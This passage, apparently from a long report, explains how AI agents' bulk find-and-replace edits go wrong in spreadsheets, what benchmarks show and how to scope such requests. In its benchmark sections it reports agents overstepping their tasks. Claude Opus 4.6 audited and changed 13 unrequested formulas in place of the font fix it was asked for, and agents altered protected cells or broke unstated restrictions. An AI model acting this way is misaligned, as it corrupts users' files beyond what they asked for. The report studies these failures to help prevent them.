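The edit can also cause trouble when the agent changes the hidden key correctly but doesn't mention it. Suppose the user decides against the new name and types HR back into the department column. The key in Codes is still People, so the 34 lookups fail even though the user seems to have restored everything.

### Changing 2025 to 2026

Suppose the user later asks the agent to move a set of accounts forward a year, and the agent replaces "2025" with "2026" everywhere. The cells in this table are also made up.

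| Cell | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | Budget 2025 | Budget 2026 | Correct |
| Amount | 12025 | 12026 | The total is too high by 1 |
| Employee's start date | 14 March 2025 | 14 March 2026 | The employee seems to have joined a year later |
| Invoice number | INV-2025-0117 | INV-2026-0117 | The number no longer matches the supplier's records |
| Link to last year's file | ='[Accounts 2025.xlsx]Summary'!B4 | ='[Accounts 2026.xlsx]Summary'!B4 | The formula reads a different file or can't find one |
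| Sum of a long column | =SUM(B2:B2025) | =SUM(B2:B2026) | The sum includes one more row |
| Note | Contract signed in 2025 | Contract signed in 2026 | The note is false |

The wrong amount is especially hard to notice. The original may be displayed as 12,025, with a comma splitting the "2025", and the change to 12,026 is too small to stand out in a total. Larger numbers can change by more, as when 120,250 becomes 120,260 or 2,025,000 becomes 2,026,000.

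Whether a date changes depends on how the agent makes the edit. Excel's dialog can match the year in a date as it appears in the formula bar. A script may instead read the date as a serial number. The serial number for 14 March 2025 is 45730, which doesn't contain "2025", but the serial number for 21 January 2015 is 42025, which does. A script that treated these numbers as text and replaced "2025" with "2026" would change 42025 to 42026, moving an employee's start date from 21 to 22 January 2015.

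The link fails visibly only if the new file doesn't exist, in which case Excel may prompt for it. If Accounts 2026.xlsx exists, the column for last year's results fills with this year's figures. A comparison of the two years then shows no growth, because it compares 2026 with itself. Microsoft's *Manage workbook links* explains that searching formulas for ".xl" finds links of this kind, since the file name is part of the formula text.

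The same replacement misses years in other forms, such as "FY25" and "2024/25". It also leaves a heading for the previous year at 2024 when it should now be 2025.

### Results that become numbers or dates

Even when a replacement puts the right characters in the right cell, Excel may store something else. According to Microsoft's *Set automatic data conversions*, Excel may convert text to a number or date after certain operations, including find and replace. For example, if an agent removes "HR-" from the employee number HR-0417, Excel can convert the remaining 0417 to the number 417.

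Formatting the cells as text beforehand doesn't reliably prevent this. Microsoft's *XL2000*, an article about Excel 2000, confirms that a replacement could turn the text 3/8 into a date and 9e5 into a number even in cells formatted as text. In Excel 2010, a forum user called PriorityOne removed the slash from codes such as 0043/ in text-formatted cells, and the codes lost their leading zeros. A code such as 0019A in the same list wasn't at risk, because its letter keeps it from being a number. Putting an apostrophe before the first code and copying that cell's format to the others preserved the zeros.

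Other replacements produce dates. According to ExcelTips' *Defeating Automatic Date Parsing*, removing the spaces from "1- 4- 9" leaves 1-4-9, which Excel converts to 1/4/2009. If HR were renamed Mar, short for Market Relations, HR-2041 would become Mar-2041, which Excel could store as a date in March 2041.

Excel keeps only 15 significant digits of a number and replaces any after that with zeros, according to Microsoft's *Keeping leading zeros and large numbers*. If an agent removes the hyphens from the card number 1234-5678-9012-3456, Excel can store it as the number 1234567890123450. Two cards that differ only in the last digit would then have the same number.

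Changing the format afterwards doesn't restore the lost characters. A custom format can display 417 as 0417, but the cell still contains the number 417. Looking up that cell's value in a list that stores 0417 as text returns #N/A, because one value is a number and the other is text. Current versions of Excel let users turn off several of these conversions, though Microsoft warns that text such as JAN-1 may still become a date.

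A Python script that writes text directly into the file usually avoids these conversions, but it can do the opposite and turn numbers into text. To search for "2025" inside numbers, a script may first convert every value to text. If it then writes all the values back as text, an amount of 500 still looks like 500, but Excel's SUM function ignores text in the cells it adds, so the total can fall to zero.

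### Replacements in sequence

If an agent replaces A with B and then B with C, every original A ends up as C, as in the pandas example where "2024-2025" became "2026-2026".

In the accounts, this can make two columns identical. Suppose one column is headed 2024 and the next 2025, and the formulas below use these headings to select each year's figures. If the agent replaces 2024 with 2025 and then 2025 with 2026, both headings become 2026. The two columns then display the same figures, and the headings no longer show which one was 2024.

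References can merge in the same way. To move each reference one column to the right, an agent might replace B with C and then C with D. The formula =B2+C2 first becomes =C2+C2 and then =D2+D2, when it should be =C2+D2. Excel displays a normal number instead of an error.

Reversing the order solves both problems. If the agent changes 2025 to 2026 before it changes 2024 to 2025, the new 2025s aren't changed again. But no order works for a swap. Suppose two departments exchange cost centres 410 and 420. Replacing 410 with 420 and then 420 with 410 leaves both at 410, and the reverse order leaves both at 420.

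A placeholder can keep the values apart. To protect SUM, a reply in *Find and Replacing Characters in a Formula* recommends changing it to ##$$!!, making the intended replacement, and then changing ##$$!! back. The placeholder must not occur anywhere else in the workbook. If the agent stops before the last step, the placeholder stays in the cells.

A one-pass mapping is simpler for a script. It lists each old text with its new text, searches for all the old texts at once, and replaces each match without searching the result again. In Python:

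```python
import re

new_text = {"2024": "2025", "2025": "2026"}
old_texts = sorted(new_text, key=len, reverse=True)
pattern = re.compile("|".join(re.escape(t) for t in old_texts))

def update(text):
    return pattern.sub(lambda match: new_text[match.group()], text)
```

With this code, update("2024-2025") returns "2025-2026". The function replaces 2024 and continues from the hyphen, so it never searches the new 2025. Sorting puts longer texts first. This matters if the list contains both "HR" and "HR Operations", because Python would otherwise match only the "HR" at the start of the longer name.

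The mapping prevents replacements from interfering with each other, but only within a single run. If an agent gets no response and runs the code again, the second run turns "2025-2026" into "2026-2026". Even one replacement can be unsafe to repeat if the new text contains the old. Replacing "HR" with "HR & People" twice produces "HR & People & People". The mapping also doesn't limit which cells the replacements match, so it would still turn the text "12025" into "12026".

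### From easiest to hardest to notice

The order in this table is a judgment based on the typical symptom of each kind. It runs from errors in the edited workbook to believable values that a reader could question only if they knew the old ones. An IFERROR formula or an approximate lookup can make an otherwise obvious problem much harder to notice.

| Kind of wrong hit | Before | After | What a reader sees |
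|---|---|---|---|
| Sheet name in a formula | =HR!B4 | =People!B4 | A request for a missing file, or an error; a wrong number if a sheet named People exists |
| Hidden lookup table left behind | A cost centre | #N/A | 34 errors on the Staff sheet, with their cause out of sight |
| Part of a word or name | Chris | CPeopleis | A garbled word, if somebody reads the cell |
| Criterion that no longer matches the data | 34 | 0 | A zero without an error; a number that is too high if the criterion excludes HR |
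| Result converted to a number or date | 0043/ | 43 | A shorter code or an unexpected date |
| Replacements in sequence | 2024 and 2025 | 2026 and 2026 | Two identical headings, or a formula that uses the same column twice |
| Cell reference | =SUM(C4:C49) | =SUM(C3:C39) | A believable total that leaves out ten rows |
| Identifier | HR-2041 | People-2041 | Nothing wrong in this workbook; a failed lookup in another file |
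| Year inside an amount | 12025 | 12026 | A believable amount and a total that is too high by 1 |

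## What tests show about agents changing the wrong cells

No published test appears to isolate find-and-replace in spreadsheets, so it is unknown how often an agent that renames a department also changes employee numbers or sheet references. The nearest evidence comes from general tests of spreadsheet and document editing. Some of these compare the whole file with a correct version, which can detect changes nobody requested, while others check only the cells that should have changed.

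### Small edits with side effects

The task about California's electricity total comes from OfficeEditBench, a test that Wu and Wu built. Its 170 tasks cover spreadsheets, presentations and text documents, and each specifies what the agent must change and what must stay the same. An agent passes a task only if the files it returns meet every requirement. The results, from September 2026, cover three AI products: WorkBuddy, Doubao and Codex.

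The 50 tasks on the easy tier each ask for a small edit to one file, such as a new date, value or formula. Codex made the requested edit correctly in all 50 but passed only 42. The eight failures were all spreadsheet tasks in which a worksheet named Lists was hidden in the original file but visible in the one Codex returned. Wu and Wu confirmed the difference by comparing the files, but don't take it as proof that the workbooks were unusable. In the example workbook, the same side effect would make the Codes sheet visible, and somebody could then change a key by accident.

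A partial score can make such side effects look minor. On the easy tier, the requested edit is worth 70 of 100 points, while leaving the other content alone is worth 10. Wu and Wu tested their grading program on 50 files that combined a correct edit with an unrelated change. The program rejected all 50 but gave them an average score of 90. Codex passed 12 of the 20 spreadsheet tasks and WorkBuddy passed 19, but both averaged 96 points. WorkBuddy's one failure scored 20.

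An agent can also change cells outside its task because it decides they need fixing. *SpreadsheetBench 2* instructed agents to leave filled cells alone unless the task required a change. One task asked for corrections to font colors in a financial model of the software company Atlassian, where blue marks typed-in numbers and black marks calculations. Claude Opus 4.6 recognized the color scheme but then began a general audit. It made 13 fixes, mostly to formulas nobody had asked about, and skipped the color changes the task required. In cell C90, where only the font should have turned blue, it changed the value from -0.3 to 0.3.

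In that edit, the agent changed cells it should have left alone and missed cells it should have changed, even though it used no search pattern. An agent can therefore depart from the request even when it rewrites cells one at a time.

### Unrequested changes in large jobs

The hard tier of OfficeEditBench has 50 tasks, each with a workbook, a presentation and a text document to update together. The workbooks have 160,000 to 220,000 rows. None of the three products passed any of the tasks.

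Wu and Wu also checked whether spreadsheet cells and formulas outside the requested edit stayed the same. This table covers only tasks where a product returned all three files in readable form.

| Product | Complete deliveries | Failed the check on other cells and formulas | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkBuddy | 46 | 33 | 72% |
| Doubao | 50 | 44 | 88% |
| Codex | 49 | 35 | 71% |

These figures are shares of deliveries, not cells. A failed check can mean one altered cell or thousands, and it doesn't show how much the changes matter.

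Some failures may also be grading errors. On the medium tier, Codex put the exact approved electricity total, 20.075477 million megawatt-hours, into a chart, but the grading program rejected it because the reference answer was rounded to 20.0755 million. In another task, the program flagged an added row about cancelled flights as an unrequested change, although the user had asked for those flights to be listed separately. Wu and Wu report both cases and note that no independent human review has tested the grading program's verdicts.

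They also warn against using the results to rank the products. Some results come from a first attempt and others from a retry, and the records don't show whether each product had the same time and resources. The hard tasks draw on only four sets of source material, so they are less varied than their number suggests. The results are stronger evidence that unrequested changes are common in large jobs than that any one product makes fewer of them.

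WorkBuddy failed 33 of the 70 medium-tier tasks, and missed changes were about as common as unrequested ones. In eight of the failures, the required changes were correct but something else had changed. In 11, the protected content was intact but a required change was missing or wrong. The other 14 had both problems. The person who ran the test reported that in one task WorkBuddy replaced an AVERAGE formula with a constant, as a script does when it writes values back over formulas.

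### Mostly correct cells in a wrong workbook

*SpreadsheetBench 2* scores edited workbooks in two ways. Its Modification score is the share of cells needing a change that end up with the right value. This is close to edit recall, and changes elsewhere in the workbook don't affect it. Its Accuracy score is the share of tasks in which every cell in the workbook is right, including those that should have stayed the same.

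Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall result of the eight models tested. On financial modeling tasks, it got 89.69% of target cells right on average but only 34% of workbooks. These scores are not evidence that the model made the requested changes and then damaged other cells.

Under the accuracy metric, a workbook is wrong if any cell in it is wrong. The financial modeling tasks require changes to 1,164.5 cells on average, so an agent could get more than 99.9% of them right, change no other cells and still fail.

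The two scores together do set a minimum for how many failures involved the target cells. A workbook that passes has all its target cells right. The shortfall of 10.31 percentage points in Modification must therefore come entirely from the 66 workbooks that failed. Across 100 tasks, that shortfall is equivalent to 10.31 workbooks with every target cell wrong, so at least 11 workbooks had some wrong or missed target cells. Unrequested changes alone can explain at most the other 55. The same calculation for the other kinds of task gives:

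| Kind of task | Modification | Accuracy | Failed workbooks | Failures with wrong or missed target cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in a template | 91.97% | 52.58% | 46 of 97 | At least 8 |
| Financial modeling | 89.69% | 34.00% | 66 of 100 | At least 11 |
| Finding and fixing errors | 50.38% | 12.00% | 88 of 100 | At least 50 |

The true numbers are probably higher, because the minimum assumes that nearly all the errors were concentrated in a few workbooks.

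A cell can also become wrong without anybody editing it. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to fill six groups of empty cells in a model of a bank. Its formulas were correct by the textbook but pointed to the wrong rows, and it got only three of 73 target cells right. Existing formulas had relied on some of the target cells being empty, and the one in E29 then displayed #VALUE! instead of 0.0236. In the example workbook, a missed key in Codes has a similar effect on the 34 cost-centre lookups.

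The software around a model can affect the two scores differently. *SpreadsheetBench 2* ran GLM-5 on 50 tasks in four setups, each with its own tools and instructions. Modification, which is based only on the target cells, varied by about four points across the setups, but Accuracy was 15.45% in the benchmark's own setup and 8.66% in both Cline and Kilo Code, two general coding tools.

### Agents that don't look far enough

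*SpreadsheetBench 2* defines six categories of failure from a sample of Claude Opus 4.6's attempts and uses an AI tool to classify each failed attempt by its main cause. The two most common were too little inspection, where the agent edits before exploring enough of the workbook, and wrong target selection, where it applies the right action to the wrong cells or sheets.

The second category is broader than its name suggests, so the share of failures in it doesn't measure how often agents overreach. In a model of Procter & Gamble, for example, the agent put the debt-to-equity formula in the right place but wrote =(F95+F90)/F103 instead of =F90/F103, because it had copied the pattern from a neighboring ratio.

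Agents can easily underreach when they inspect too little of a workbook. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested whether agents can answer professionals' questions about complete workbooks. One question asked for all tenancies with a rent discount about to end or a break clause the tenant could use. The model Muse Spark 1.3 listed six tenancies, all correct, but missed three that qualified only because of their break clauses. The break clauses were on a separate tab, where a filter hid one of them. By the measures used for edits, the model's precision was 100% and its recall was 67%.

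The test grades written answers rather than file edits, but an agent that edited from the same list would leave three tenancies unchanged. Newer models have not solved the wider problem of finding everything relevant in a workbook. The best of the 20 configurations tested, Gemini 4 Argon, answered correctly in 38.3% of attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 30.3%. An attempt counts as correct only if it meets every criterion for the question, so the failures include other kinds of mistake too.

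SheetAlign, a framework from Wang and colleagues, offers some evidence that it helps to have the model examine the workbook before editing it. Before writing any code, the model fills in a short form: where to edit, which parts of the workbook to read, what to change, how to write the result, and what could go wrong. The software then supplies the relevant cells, headers and formulas, along with documentation for the openpyxl functions the model predicts it will need. If the code fails to run, the model can try to repair it up to twice.

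Wang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-4B, a small model, on SpreadsheetBench, the predecessor of *SpreadsheetBench 2*. Without further training, the model's average accuracy rose from 13.5% to 29.2%. Part of the gain came from an increase in the share of programs that ran successfully, from 69.1% to 97.1%. But when the researchers removed only the inspection step, accuracy fell to 21.4% while 96.7% of programs still ran. Inspection therefore seems to have helped the model write correct edits, not just code that runs.

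The gain may not carry over fully to a request like the one about HR. Each task in this test specifies where the result belongs, such as a particular cell or range. "HR is now called People" gives no location, so the agent has to find the department column, the Summary formulas and the hidden key on its own. The evaluation also compares only the target cells with the correct answer, so damage elsewhere in the workbook would not lower the score.

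### Training on edit precision and recall

A model trained only on whether a task succeeded gets no credit for a nearly correct edit. Wang and colleagues therefore use a correctness score that also rewards progress:

correctness score = 0.75 × harmonic mean of edit precision and recall + 0.25 × task success

Task success is 1 if the whole task is correct and 0 otherwise. Replacing every "hr" in the example workbook and changing only the department column would both score 0. A graded score that counts all changes would give the first about 0.42 and the second about 0.70. The graded score rewards the model for avoiding the 61 wrong changes even before it can find all 39 intended cells.

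That depends on whether edits outside the target range count against the program, which the paper doesn't specify. It describes the score as progress over the required edits to target cells. If outside edits don't count, and the target range is the department column, replacing every "hr" would have perfect precision despite damaging names, employee numbers and formulas.

Training with the graded score raised accuracy on SpreadsheetBench slightly, from 29.3% to 30.4%. The researchers started with a model trained without the score, then used the score to train one version of it to write programs and another to review them. They report accuracy and successful execution but not the finished system's precision and recall, so the results don't show whether the training reduced unrequested changes.

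### Repeated edits, with and without tools

A user may ask an agent for many edits to the same file over several weeks, and errors can build up. Laban, Schnabel and Neville studied this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) with a test called DELEGATE-52, which covers 52 kinds of text file, including accounting ledgers, recipes, Python code and spreadsheets. Each test consists of pairs of opposite edits, such as splitting a ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merging them back in date order. A perfect model would return the original content, so any difference is an error.

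After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4 had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content, compared with about 50% across all 19 models. About 80% of the damage occurred in pairs of edits that lowered the score by at least ten points, so a series of clean edits is weak evidence that the next one will be clean. The stronger models were also more likely to corrupt content than to delete it, which makes the damage harder to notice.

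Laban and colleagues consider a model ready for a kind of file if it preserves at least 98% of the content after 20 edits. Python was the only kind for which most models met this standard, so most failed it for spreadsheets. In an experiment on five kinds of file, including spreadsheets, GPT 5.4 preserved 91.4% of the content in files of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 59.9% in files of about 10,000 tokens.

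In the main experiment, the models wrote out each edited file in full. Laban and colleagues also tested four GPT models with tools to read and write files and run code. All four scored lower with the tools, by six points on average. GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. The researchers had expected that tools might prevent some of the damage, because a model could make a targeted change by search-and-replace or code instead of copying everything.

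This doesn't mean search-and-replace made the results worse. The models often wrote the new file by hand even when they could run code. GPT 5.4 relied on code alone for 45% of its edits, and GPT 4.1 for 10%. The researchers had also excluded tasks that a short program could complete, which would rule out simple replacements. They suggest that the extra text the models had to process when using tools may have contributed to the decline.

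Pairs of opposite edits are also a poor way to detect overreach in a bulk replacement. Suppose an agent replaces every "hr" in the example workbook with "People" and then replaces every "People" with "HR". The 34 employee numbers and the six references to the budget sheet return to their original text, so a comparison with the original would miss 40 of the 61 wrong changes, though all of them were in the workbook after the first edit. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that a poor first edit can still score well if it is easy to reverse.

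Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a later clarification from the researchers' employer, describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test. It reports a loss of 19% to 34% for strong models over 20 edits, and cautions that the experiment's simple tools don't represent finished products. Microsoft says such products can limit the damage with repeated checks and tools built for specific file types, but the note gives no measurements of how much these precautions help.

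### How the same tests would score the HR edit

Whether a test detects overreach can depend on the measure it uses. This table applies the measures to two edits from the example workbook. In the comparison limited to target cells, the assumed target is the department column.

| Measure | Replace every "hr" | Change only the department column |
|---|---|---|
| Modification in *SpreadsheetBench 2* | 100% | 87% |
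| Accuracy in *SpreadsheetBench 2* | Fail | Fail |
| Every requirement met, as in Wu and Wu | Fail | Fail |
| Comparison of target cells only, as in Wang and colleagues | Pass | Pass |

Modification gives a perfect score to the edit that wrongly changed 61 cells. A whole-workbook comparison fails both edits, but a "fail" doesn't show that one changed too much and the other too little.

For someone supervising an agent, Codex's results on the easy tier give the clearest lesson, which is that an agent can make every requested change correctly and still alter something else in the file. The tests can't show whether a bulk replacement is riskier than the alternatives, because none of them compares different ways of making the same replacement. To find out, researchers could give agents requests like the one about HR, in workbooks where the researchers already know the intended cells. Each agent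 would make the replacement three ways, with a replace function, a script and individual cell edits, and the researchers would report precision and recall for each method.

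## Deciding what the request covers

The request "HR is now called People, update the workbook" doesn't mention employee numbers, the budget tab or the hidden Codes sheet. The agent has to decide whether the request covers each of them to arrive at the 39 intended cells. *A Taxonomy and Taxonomy-Guided Benchmark Reduction for Spreadsheet Tasks* (2026) rates the clarity of spreadsheet requests from 1, where nobody could act without clarification, to 5, where only one interpretation is possible. This request is about a 2 or a 3, because the main intent is clear but several readings are plausible.

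An agent can clarify a request to replace "HR" by writing down the scope before it searches. The scope lists the cells to change, the cells to keep and the number of changes to expect, which the user can then check. According to *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), agents that deliver a finished result in one step prevent users from seeing which columns the agent used or which rows it filtered.

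To write the scope, the agent reads the names of all sheets (including hidden ones), the column headers, sample rows and the formulas, without changing anything yet.

### Five questions in order

1. Which entity does the user mean?
2. Which sheets and columns hold it?
3. Does the change include labels, identifiers, formula criteria and sheet names?
4. Should past records keep the old name?
5. Which other cells depend on the ones that change?

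In the example, "HR" appears in a column of departments on the Staff sheet, so it refers to a department. In other workbooks, "HR" could mean heart rate or Croatia, whose country code is HR.

The entity comes first because agents do badly when the target is vague. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, using tasks in running software systems, such as deleting an old branch of code. They varied only the wording of each request. When the request named the exact target, the agent did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which it acted. When the request used a phrase that fit several candidates, such as "the old one", that share was only 8.6%. A vague description of the action did less harm, lowering the share from 50.9% to 29.4%. Most of the models were small or are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

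Next, the agent locates the department. In the Staff sheet, 34 cells in the Department column contain only "HR". The agent can confirm this number before searching, because the Summary formula =COUNTIF(Staff!C:C,"HR") displays 34.

The third question adds the four Summary formulas, whose criterion has to match the Department column, bringing the count to 38. The employee numbers stay unchanged because they are identifiers, and the six references to the budget sheet change only if the user wants to rename its tab.

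The example workbook has no past records, so the fourth question adds nothing to the count. But suppose it also had a sheet with last year's published headcount, and Summary compared the two years by department name. If the agent changed "HR" on that sheet, the sheet would no longer match the published report. If it left the old name, Summary would have no figure for the People department last year.

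To answer the last question, the agent follows the formulas that use the changed cells. The cost-centre lookups lead it to the department key in Codes, the 39th cell. The lookup formulas don't change and should display the same cost centres after the edit as before.

### Evidence in the workbook and decisions for the user

Four kinds of evidence can answer many of these questions without the user's help.

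| Evidence | How it helps |
|---|---|
| Headers | "Department" and "Employee number" separate two columns that both contain "HR". |
| Data types | In the request to change 2025 to 2026, they separate a start date stored as a date from an amount stored as a number. |
| Validation lists | A list of the entries that a column allows shows which names count as departments. |
| Lookups | They show which keys must match the changed text. |

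A validation list may need to change too. If somebody typed the allowed departments into the validation rule instead of storing them in cells, a search through the cells won't find them, and the drop-down menu will still show HR.

Other decisions depend on facts outside the file. Only the user can decide whether to rename the budget tab, since either name would work. The user also has to decide whether to restate last year's reports under the new name, which depends on who uses them and what the firm has already published. The agent also can't see whether another workbook looks up figures in this one by the name "HR".

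The agent should read the workbook before deciding what to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on database and programming tasks with information removed or obscured, and measured how many of the gaps they asked about. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. In the example, an agent that asked questions before reading the workbook wouldn't know that the Codes sheet existed.

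### The scope in writing

For the example, the agent could write:

```text
Request: HR is now called People, update the workbook
Entity:  the HR department

Change "HR" to "People" in:
  Staff, Department column, cells with only "HR"     34
  Summary, formulas that use "HR" as a criterion      4
  Codes (hidden sheet), the department key "HR"       1
Expected count: 39 cells on 3 sheets

An agent replacing "HR" in a workbook should leave some matches unchanged. These are employee numbers such as HR-2041, the tab named HR and the 6 formulas that refer to it, and employees' names and other words that contain "hr".

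Should look the same afterwards:
  Cost centres in Staff, headcounts and totals in Summary

Assumption: the budget tab keeps its name
For the user: does any other file look up "HR" here?
```

The expected count comes from the roles of the cells, so it doesn't depend on how many cells a search for "HR" finds. The user can overrule the decisions recorded in the list of cells to leave unchanged. If the user also wants to rename the tab, only two lines need to change.

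*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar step that Microsoft researchers built and tested in Excel. In this Plan Mode, the agent can read the workbook but not edit it. The agent asks questions and then presents a plan of up to seven one-sentence steps. If the user leaves a question unanswered, the agent doesn't ask it again. Where necessary, it makes an assumption and states it in the plan.

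Each of the 24 participants completed one task with Plan Mode and one without it. With Plan Mode, they answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions and spent an average of 1.4 turns refining the result, instead of 2.2. But they took longer, 10.4 minutes instead of 8.8, and their finished workbooks were similar. The tasks were open-ended, such as making a household budget or choosing a film, so the study doesn't show whether a plan prevents wrong changes in a bulk replacement. Only 10 participants changed the first plan they saw. Most of the plans may have been good, but users may also accept a mistaken scope if it looks reasonable.

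### Proceed, ask or take the request broadly

An agent can start with the changes it is sure of and report the rest. The user asked for an edited workbook, and a question delays it. *DUET* (2026) includes an Excel agent prompt, developed through automated training, that takes a similar approach. Under this prompt, the agent must not ask for permission when the target is clear. It may ask only if the request is ambiguous and there is no reasonable default, and even then it must complete the clear part first. The prompt was developed for SpreadsheetBench, which scores the edited workbook, so the training may have favored acting over asking. *SpreadsheetBench 2* also sets a narrow default with its instruction to leave filled cells alone.

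In the example, the narrowest reading covers only the 34 department cells, so the HR headcount in Summary drops to 0 and all 34 cost-centre lookups fail. Reporting the other five cells in a message isn't enough, because the user may open the workbook or send it to someone before reading the message. A narrow reading is therefore safe only if it includes the dependent cells, but it can leave out optional changes such as renaming the tab.

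The case for asking first is that an agent will probably break restrictions that only the user knows about. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 tasks, five models and four harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. When requests left out the restrictions, agents completed 77.5% of the tasks, about as many as with full information, but every completed run broke a restriction. The test made mistakes easy by offering tools that broke the rules, so violations would probably be less common in ordinary work. "Keep the employee numbers" is one such restriction, because an agent could complete the renaming without learning that payroll needs the old numbers.

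Asking has drawbacks too. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of programming tasks, warns that too many questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result. Users may also stop reading them. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests. In the example, asking whether to update the Summary formulas would be pointless because they visibly depend on the department column.

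The instruction "change HR to People everywhere" can reasonably be read broadly, since a user who added "everywhere" may be annoyed to find HR still on a tab. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should go beyond the specific instruction and understand what people intend, while remaining faithful to that intent.

Suppose the agent therefore renames the tab and changes every "HR" that stands alone or is next to punctuation. That changes 79 cells, including the 34 employee numbers, and payroll can no longer find any of those employees. "Everywhere" is better understood as meaning every place the department's name appears, including hidden sheets and perhaps the tab. That excludes the employee numbers, because the "HR" in them isn't the department's name.

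### A rule for cells in doubt

When the workbook contains enough evidence to settle what the request covers, the agent should follow it without asking. Otherwise, it should compare the harm of changing cells that should stay the same with the harm of leaving cells that should change. If one mistake would do little harm and be easy to correct later, the agent can risk it and report what it did. If both would be harmful or hard to correct, it should ask before the first edit.

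The number of cells also matters:

expected cost of a guess = chance that it is wrong × cells in doubt × cost of repairing each cell

Suppose the agent is 90% sure "everywhere" includes the 34 employee numbers, and payroll would need 15 minutes to trace and repair each one changed by mistake. Changing them all has an expected repair time of 0.1 × 34 × 15, or 51 minutes. A question might take the user two minutes. Wrongly leaving the numbers alone would also take little time to fix, because the agent can change them later in one step.

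The table applies the rule to the example and to the imagined sheet of past headcounts.

| Cells in doubt | If the agent changes them wrongly | If it leaves them wrongly | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Summary formulas and the key in Codes | Unlikely, since the formulas show the dependence | Headcount of 0 and 34 failed lookups | Change |
| 34 employee numbers | Payroll lookups fail, perhaps weeks later | The user makes another request | Leave and report |
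| Budget tab and six formulas | The user has to change the name back | The user makes another request | Leave and report |
| Last year's headcounts | The sheet no longer matches the published report | The comparison with last year fails | Ask first |

Developers shouldn't expect an agent to apply such a rule unprompted. Ji and colleagues also varied how much damage a mistake could do. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the possible damage was small and in 64.0% when it could spread to other people and couldn't be undone. They asked more often when the target was vaguer, but not when the possible damage was greater.

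OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says agents should fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling side effects. For a workbook, that favors the smallest change that keeps the formulas working.

### How well agents ask

Agents often fail to ask for missing information even when they can. On the database tasks in HiL-Bench, the four models solved 86% to 91% when they had all the information, but 5% to 39% when they had to find the gaps and ask about them. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop in simulated apps for shopping, email and other everyday tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 78.1% of the tasks when its instructions included the answers, but 41.8% when it had to ask. In failed runs, agents asked only 37% to 40% of the necessary questions.

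AppWorld-UL also covers requests that can't be met as stated and actions that need approval, and both could come up in the example. If the user wants to rename the budget tab to People but the workbook already has a sheet with that name, the agent has to explain the conflict and ask for another name.

When agents do ask questions, they often ask about the wrong things. Huang and colleagues estimated that full answers to the agents' questions would have raised the success rate by 24.1 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3.2 points when the restrictions were missing. Users should therefore state what must stay the same, even if the agent can ask questions.

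The software around a model, called its harness, can affect how often the model asks the user questions. In three of the harnesses in AM-Bench, models asked questions in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs with incomplete or ambiguous requests, compared with 26.6% in the fourth. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, the same model asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex and 10.5% in OpenCode. The researchers suspect that a dedicated tool for asking the user caused the difference.

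Telling a model to ask may not be enough. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models given only that instruction either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to get the missing information. A useful question about the example would name the item and the default, as in "Should I rename the HR budget tab too? I'll leave it unless you say so."

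When an agent gets clarification also matters. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents the missing information at different points in a task. In one set of tasks with an unclear goal, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded was 0.40 without the information and 0.78 when agents received it after 10% of the work. Providing it after 70% of the work no longer helped. In a separate test of 100 sessions per model, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked their first question about halfway through.

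The best time to ask about a bulk replacement is after reading the workbook and before writing to it. By then the agent knows what to ask, and it has no edits to undo if the answer is unexpected.

### Inferring the edit from the document

An agent that doesn't ask the user what to change has to infer it from the file. Ding, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this in *WordInferBench*, using formatting in Word documents. They reset the formatting of one object, such as a table or picture, and asked agents to restore it. Each of the 280 tasks came in three versions. One listed every change, another pointed to a similar object as an example, and the third named only the object to fix, so the agent had to find a suitable example elsewhere in the document.

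The table shows the share of tasks in which every required change was correct.

| Who did the task | Changes listed | Example given | Inferred from the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 62.9% | 77.1% | 40.7% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 55.4% | 43.6% | 25.7% |
| People | 50.0% | 43.3% | 34.0% |

All six agents tested did worst when they had to infer the changes. Pointing to an example helped Opus 4.6 but not GPT-5.5, so it isn't a reliable substitute for listing the changes. People also did worst when they had to infer the changes. Across the three versions, they generally made individual changes correctly but tended to miss some required ones.

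Finding the right example was only part of the difficulty. When GPT-5.5 only had to choose a suitable object to copy from, it was right 81.2% of the time. It failed 44.6% of the tasks even when given a list of every change, so some of its other failures came from carrying out the edit.

The benchmark uses Word files, and each task involves formatting a single object, so its percentages don't show how often an agent would identify the right cells in a spreadsheet. Renaming HR may be easier in one respect, because formulas show which cells depend on which, while a Word document may have no such link between two similar tables. But the agent has to find 39 cells on three sheets, whereas in the benchmark it already knows where the object is.

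Even when a request named a single target, agents sometimes changed other content. When Opus 4.6 had to infer the formatting, 89.6% of its documents passed a check that nothing outside the target had changed. The rest failed because of changes such as altered text or formatting that spread to unrelated objects.

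## Previewing and counting matches before the edit

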